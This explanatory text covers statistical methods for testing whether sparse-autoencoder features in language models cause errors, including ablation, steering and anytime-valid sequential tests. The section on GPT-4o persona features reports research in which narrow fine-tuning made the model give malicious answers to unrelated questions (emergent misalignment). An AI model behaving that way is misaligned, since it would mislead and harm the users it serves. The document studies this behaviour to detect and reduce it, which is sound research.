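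Features linked to both uncertainty and wrong answers behaved differently. Patel and colleagues suppressed these features one at a time on half of the questions and kept the 55 in Llama that made the answer probabilities more decisive without lowering accuracy. Suppressing all 55 together on the other half raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0%, while suppressing a matched set of random features left it at 62.0%. When they selected features without the accuracy requirement, accuracy on the second half fell by almost 11 points. This two-stage design selects interventions by their measured effect and checks them on fresh questions, but the final test covered only the whole set, so it doesn't support claims about any single feature.

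Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, took more precautions. They used eight multiple-choice data sets with Gemma 3 1B and 4B and split the questions into about 60% for discovery, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Every question appeared in three prompt formats and four answer orders. They measured how much each feature's activation depended on the letter of the right answer, the prompt format, the order of the answers, and the topic or wording, and rejected any feature above the 80th percentile on any of these measures. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 met this and several other criteria. They kept the best 300, then narrowed these to 55, mainly by how strongly each feature's direction pointed towards or away from the right answer's letter.

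On the test questions, the researchers set each feature to zero, set it to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. They measured the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Editing the selected features within the question or the answer options shifted the margin by an average of 0.187 in either direction, compared with 0.146 for random active features. A shift of 0.187 would change a 50–50 choice between two answers to about 55–45. Adjusting for the size of the edits and other differences reduced the gap between selected and random features to 0.021, with a confidence interval that included zero. The gap remained clear only for edits within the answer options. At the last token of the prompt, the selected features had smaller effects than random ones.

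Very few answers changed. Out of 41,280 edits to the question or options, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 did the reverse. The selected features still corrected a larger share of wrong answers than random features did (0.19% against 0.06%), so they had some influence. But they were no more consistent than random features in whether they helped or hurt across prompt formats and answer orders, so it is hard to call any of them a cause of errors.

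The study also shows that features with a large effect on the model's output don't necessarily explain its errors. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, another method for finding features linked to errors, and its features moved the margin at the last token about eleven times as far as those from their own method. But the HalluSAE features did not detectably correct more answers, and 95.5% of them failed the filter for format and wording in every setting. A feature that helps the model produce an answer letter, for example, will influence both right and wrong answers.

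### Persona features in GPT-4o

Features shortlisted by activation sometimes control a behaviour. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, can lead it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) searched a dictionary of 2.1 million features for the ones responsible.

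Wang and colleagues ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased most. They then steered the original model with each feature and selected the ten that produced the most misaligned answers with no more than 10% incoherent. The strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Steering the fine-tuned models away from these features also reduced their misalignment. This result is more convincing than the increase in the original model, because they had picked the ten for producing misalignment, which inflates the features' apparent strength in that direction.

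The ten features ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by increase in activation, so a shortlist of 50 would have kept only two of them. The first stage worked because it kept 1,000 features, and a laboratory of that size had the resources to steer them all.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a later replication on four open models, found that a feature's rank by activation change was unrelated to its effect on misalignment. The study took the 200 features with the largest increases in activation for each fine-tuning data set and used the features' descriptions to pick about 30 per model for steering, including some that fine-tuning had suppressed. About 20% of these candidates produced misalignment. Random features from the same top 200 almost never did, so in this case the descriptions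 did more than the activations to separate influential features from the rest. The most effective feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

The persona search was easier than most. It used the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, so differences in topic or wording could not produce the shift, as they can when a researcher compares failures with successes. Wang and colleagues also point out that they already knew the behaviour, that a grader could detect it easily, and that the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the features responsible were likely to be among the most visible changes.

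### Confirming influence on fresh prompts

The proof that confirmation controls the familywise error rate also applies to interventions, as long as the prompts are fresh and the p-values are valid. For each feature and prompt, the researcher runs the model with and without editing the feature and records the difference in output. Both runs use the same prompt, so its words, topic and length can't explain the difference. This removes the confounding that affects correlations, although the result still applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

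The null hypothesis has to change because removing an active feature nearly always alters the output slightly. "No effect on any prompt" is therefore false for almost every feature, and a single prompt is enough to disprove it. More useful hypotheses are that the average effect over prompts is zero, that it is below a minimum worth reporting, or that it is no larger than the effect of a random feature. The random features need to match the tested ones in how often they activate and how large the edits are. In the Gemma 3 study, adjusting for these and other differences roughly halved the selected features' advantage over random ones.

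Prompts on which a feature is inactive provide no information about the effect of ablating it, so only active prompts count toward the sample size. If a feature's average effect is 0.3 times the standard deviation of its effects across active prompts, a test at the threshold for 50 features (0.001) needs about 190 active prompts for 80% power. For rarely active features, a researcher can get a p-value by randomly flipping the signs of the effects, assuming that they are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. With $k$ active prompts, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2^{1-k}$, so a feature needs at least 11 active prompts to pass at 0.001.

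Trying five kinds of edit at three positions on fifty features takes 750 tests, so it is better to use the screening sample to pick one edit for each feature.

A feature may influence the output even if ablating it has no effect. If the output depends on the larger of two activations, and both are equally high, removing either one changes nothing, while removing both may change a great deal. Some of the inert features in Llama could be redundant in this way, so ablating groups of similar features would be a fairer test. Steering can overstate a feature's influence, because a strong enough push can produce a behaviour through a direction that the model hardly uses on ordinary prompts. A successful steering experiment therefore shows that a feature can produce the behaviour, but an ablation is needed to show that the behaviour normally depends on it.

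The first stage may need to change too. Correlation screening can drop an influential feature when other features cancel its effect. A researcher could instead rank every feature in the dictionary by its average first-order effect over the screening sample, keep the top 50 and ablate those on fresh prompts. No sure screening theorem covers this gradient ranking, but the second stage's error guarantee doesn't depend on one.

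### Tests that can stop at any time

Every ablation needs its own run of the model, so stopping as soon as a result looks clear saves compute. Tests based on e-values allow researchers to check after every batch of prompts and stop at the first significant result. Doing this with ordinary p-values raises the error rate above its intended level.

For each feature, the researcher starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after every prompt by a factor whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The running product $E_t$ is called an e-process. By a result known as Ville's inequality,

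$$P\!\left(E_t \geq \tfrac{d}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \leq \frac{\alpha}{d},$$

and adding this up over $d$ features keeps the familywise error rate at or below $\alpha$, whenever the researcher stops. For 50 features and $\alpha = 0.05$, a feature passes once its score reaches 1,000.

One simple version compares the effect of ablating the shortlisted feature with the effect of ablating a matched random feature on the same prompt. The factor is 1.5 if the shortlisted feature has the larger effect and 0.5 if it does not, so it averages 1 when the two outcomes are equally likely. If the shortlisted feature has the larger effect on 80% of prompts, its score reaches 1,000 after a little under 40 prompts on average. If it has the larger effect on only 60%, its score tends to shrink. With factors of 1.2 and 0.8, the score in the 60% case would tend to grow instead, but would take about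 340 prompts to reach 1,000.

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026 workshop paper) tests whether each feature is necessary for the output, using e-processes built from paired ablations. It then controls the FDR with the e-value procedure described earlier. On artificial data with known answers and a target of 0.05, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs and found features with larger effects more often. On the name-prediction task in GPT-2 small, it found six features among 89 candidates, five of which have published interpretations that fit the task.

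Khera also reports that knockoffs with a Gaussian fit found nothing on the same data. This comparison is limited because knockoffs test the conditional null, not necessity. Also, at a target of 0.05, the standard version selects either no features or at least 20, so it could not have returned a list of six. The e-value each feature needs also depends on the choice of error rate. With 89 candidates and six discoveries, the FDR procedure requires about 297, while familywise control by Ville's inequality would require 1,780.

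Researchers often decide which feature to ablate next after seeing the last result. Guo and colleagues suggest that confidence sequences, which Asiaee applied to adaptive evaluation of causal claims in 2026, could allow valid inference in that situation. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, that all contain the true effect with a chosen probability, so it estimates the effect at every stage as well as testing it. Prompts that share a template are still a problem for these sequential methods. If a feature has a strong effect on one template, the next prompt from that template will probably show the same effect, and the expected factor is then above 1 even if the average effect over all templates is zero. Updating the score once per template, with the templates in random order, avoids this.
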